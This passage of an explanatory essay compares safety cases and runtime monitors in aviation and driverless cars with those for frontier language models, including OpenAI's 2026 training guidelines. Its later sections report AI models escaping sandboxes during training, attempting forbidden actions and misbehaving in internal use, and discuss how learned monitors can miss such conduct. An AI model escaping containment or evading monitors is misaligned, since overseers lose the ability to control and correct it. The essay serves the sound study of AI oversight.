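| 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 1.001 × 10^-5 |

Once *C* is included, making the monitor ten times more trustworthy reduces the bound by less than half. The architecture still saves a lot of testing, since showing a bound of 1.1 × 10^-5 directly would take about 270,000 trials. But the bound stays above one in a million unless the assessor can justify a much lower value for *C*.

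### What the monitor sees, and what it checks

Fog can blind both the monitor and the network if they use the same camera. If the monitor's code is flawless but its camera misses the danger on one in ten of the demands where the network fails, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as the 10^-6 bound suggests. The bound remains valid because "perfect" applies to the whole monitor, including its sensors, and this monitor is not perfect.

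Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a driverless car often needs AI to perceive other road users, so nobody can plausibly claim that the guard is perfect. Radar would help, but it may detect an obstacle ahead without distinguishing a child from a plastic bag. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and several layers of guards, with an innermost layer that engineers can verify by conventional means. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the calculation to a monitor that is only "quasi-perfect".

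A monitor can also work correctly but check the wrong thing. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines over Europe, although it had plenty of fuel, and landed at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between the tanks, and that the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults that were acceptable for flight. The one judged healthier could not send anything, so the pumps received no commands and the tanks feeding two engines ran dry. A separate device also measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both pump computers had failed.

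Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check a claim from the safety case, such as a minimum level in each engine's tank, rather than whether a component follows its own requirements. Engineers can write such a claim in a formal language and have a tool generate the monitor from it, a technique called *runtime verification*.

The designers of the A340 may have suppressed the alarm to avoid false warnings, which are the other drawback of a monitor. A car's monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, and each time the car behind may hit it. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the chance that it misses a real danger. A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger. A reactor can shut down and a car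 can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs another system to take over.

### What standards and regulators accept

In civil aviation, proof can replace some tests. Aircraft software has to meet the objectives of the DO-178C standard, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows developers to meet some of them by formal analysis. The developers must justify the method and its assumptions, and they still have to run tests on the target computer.

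UL 4600, a standard for automated driving first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists hazards to consider in it, but sets no number of test miles. ISO 21448, another such standard, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example because a camera cannot see a pedestrian against low sun. Developers following it are expected to look for dangerous scenarios they do not yet know about. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the experiments used in this search are often massive but still incomplete, and that critics want to add formal methods.

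Regulators also combine methods. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has developed an approach to automated driving that uses a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also combine tests with an audit and reports on vehicles in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must report certain crashes to the federal government.

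These methods can be used to check each other. Track tests can show that a simulator is wrong, and monitoring can reveal a scenario missing from the catalogue. But trials before release can't show a regulator that a new self-driving car causes fewer deaths than human drivers, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The decision to allow the first cars on the road therefore depends on the rest of the safety case.

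### Safety cases for frontier language models

Developers of the most capable language models have begun to adopt the same idea. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what such cases might look like. The company thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and proposed aiming instead for a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

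Many of OpenAI's guidelines address weaknesses in testing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should measure how often a model recognises tests and stop if it does so too often. They should also attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models run, and keep records that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review the case, each with a veto, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

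The guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi welcomed them but doubted that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about relying on a list of risks, a weakness shared by the last row in the car's table.

Bloomfield and Rushby would put most of the weight on the surroundings of the model, because its inner workings are so opaque. They regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. On their approach, the evidence for a language model might look like this:

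| Claim | What tests can support | What proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely attempts something forbidden | A rate for situations like those tested | Very little at present |
| A monitor notices the attempt | A detection rate for known kinds of attempt | Exact rules, such as a ban on certain commands |
| The sandbox contains the model | Failure of the attacks tried so far | Correct isolation and access control |
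| Staff can stop the model | The time a shutdown takes | Correct shutdown software |

Galois, a company that works on formal verification, gives memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries as examples of what to prove in its post *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Such a proof also has to cover the system's settings. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a DNS configuration mistake. A proof that the sandbox's code was correct would not have prevented this.

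The two-factor bound does not apply to the monitors now used on these models, because the monitors are learned components and nobody can plausibly call them perfect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass any concerns to automated investigators. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of misbehaviour in tests may catch much less from a newer model that misbehaves in unfamiliar ways. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and models with similar training could miss the same problems.

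Laws so far leave much of this to the developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It covers models released outside the company and, in some cases, internal use where a model might evade oversight. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not settle how this would be enforced, and that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI published for its main suggested measure.

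### Release in stages

A developer can release a system to a few users and expand the release only if it behaves well. Each stage is a trial under more realistic conditions than the last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in a sandbox, use by employees, and use by the public), with a safety review before each move.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low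 severity. The replay is a useful check that the safeguards work on the failures that prompted them, but it did not include any others.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how putting a system into service in stages can reduce the testing needed before release. An aircraft type may fly a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. They argue that if engineers already have good reason to think the design has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first year of service, and the 100,000 hours flown that year can then help to justify the next.

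The size of the remaining risk depends on that prior confidence. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the design has no faults, and assumes the worst about the other 5 per cent, can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate that the chance of a first year without failure is at least 96 per cent. An assessor who knows nothing about the design beyond the 10,000 hours would put that chance at one in 11.

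The first passengers face a 4 per cent risk over 100,000 hours, which is about 360 times the airliner requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that this approach exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. Their answer depends on having a strong safety case before the first flight, and developers of language models do not yet have one for their systems.

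Staged release works best when small failures come before large ones. Aviation rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault often shows up first as an incident that everyone survives. Airlines report it, investigators find the cause, and the regulator orders a repair. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop that suggests that, under plausible assumptions, this process makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

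AI developers can likewise learn from attempts that their safeguards stop. If one attempted forbidden action in 100 gets through, counting every attempt gives about 100 times as much data as counting only those that succeed. The commentator who doubted OpenAI's guidelines wanted blocked attempts to count as incidents under those guidelines, which would make such counting routine.

Monitoring takes resources even when nothing goes wrong. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Staff must pause suspicious activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. The company has also built a control that can stop further output within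 35 seconds of an order.

Stopping a system limits the damage only if most of the damage has yet to happen. In the cases that Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes, alerts came about 15 to 30 minutes after a model escaped. That is soon enough to interrupt a break-in that takes a day, but too late to recover data that a model copied in the first minute. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rule out any strategy that relies on recovering and learning afterwards for systems whose failures would be irreversible. Monitoring can still provide early warnings for those systems, but the evidence that they are safe has to exist before the first release.
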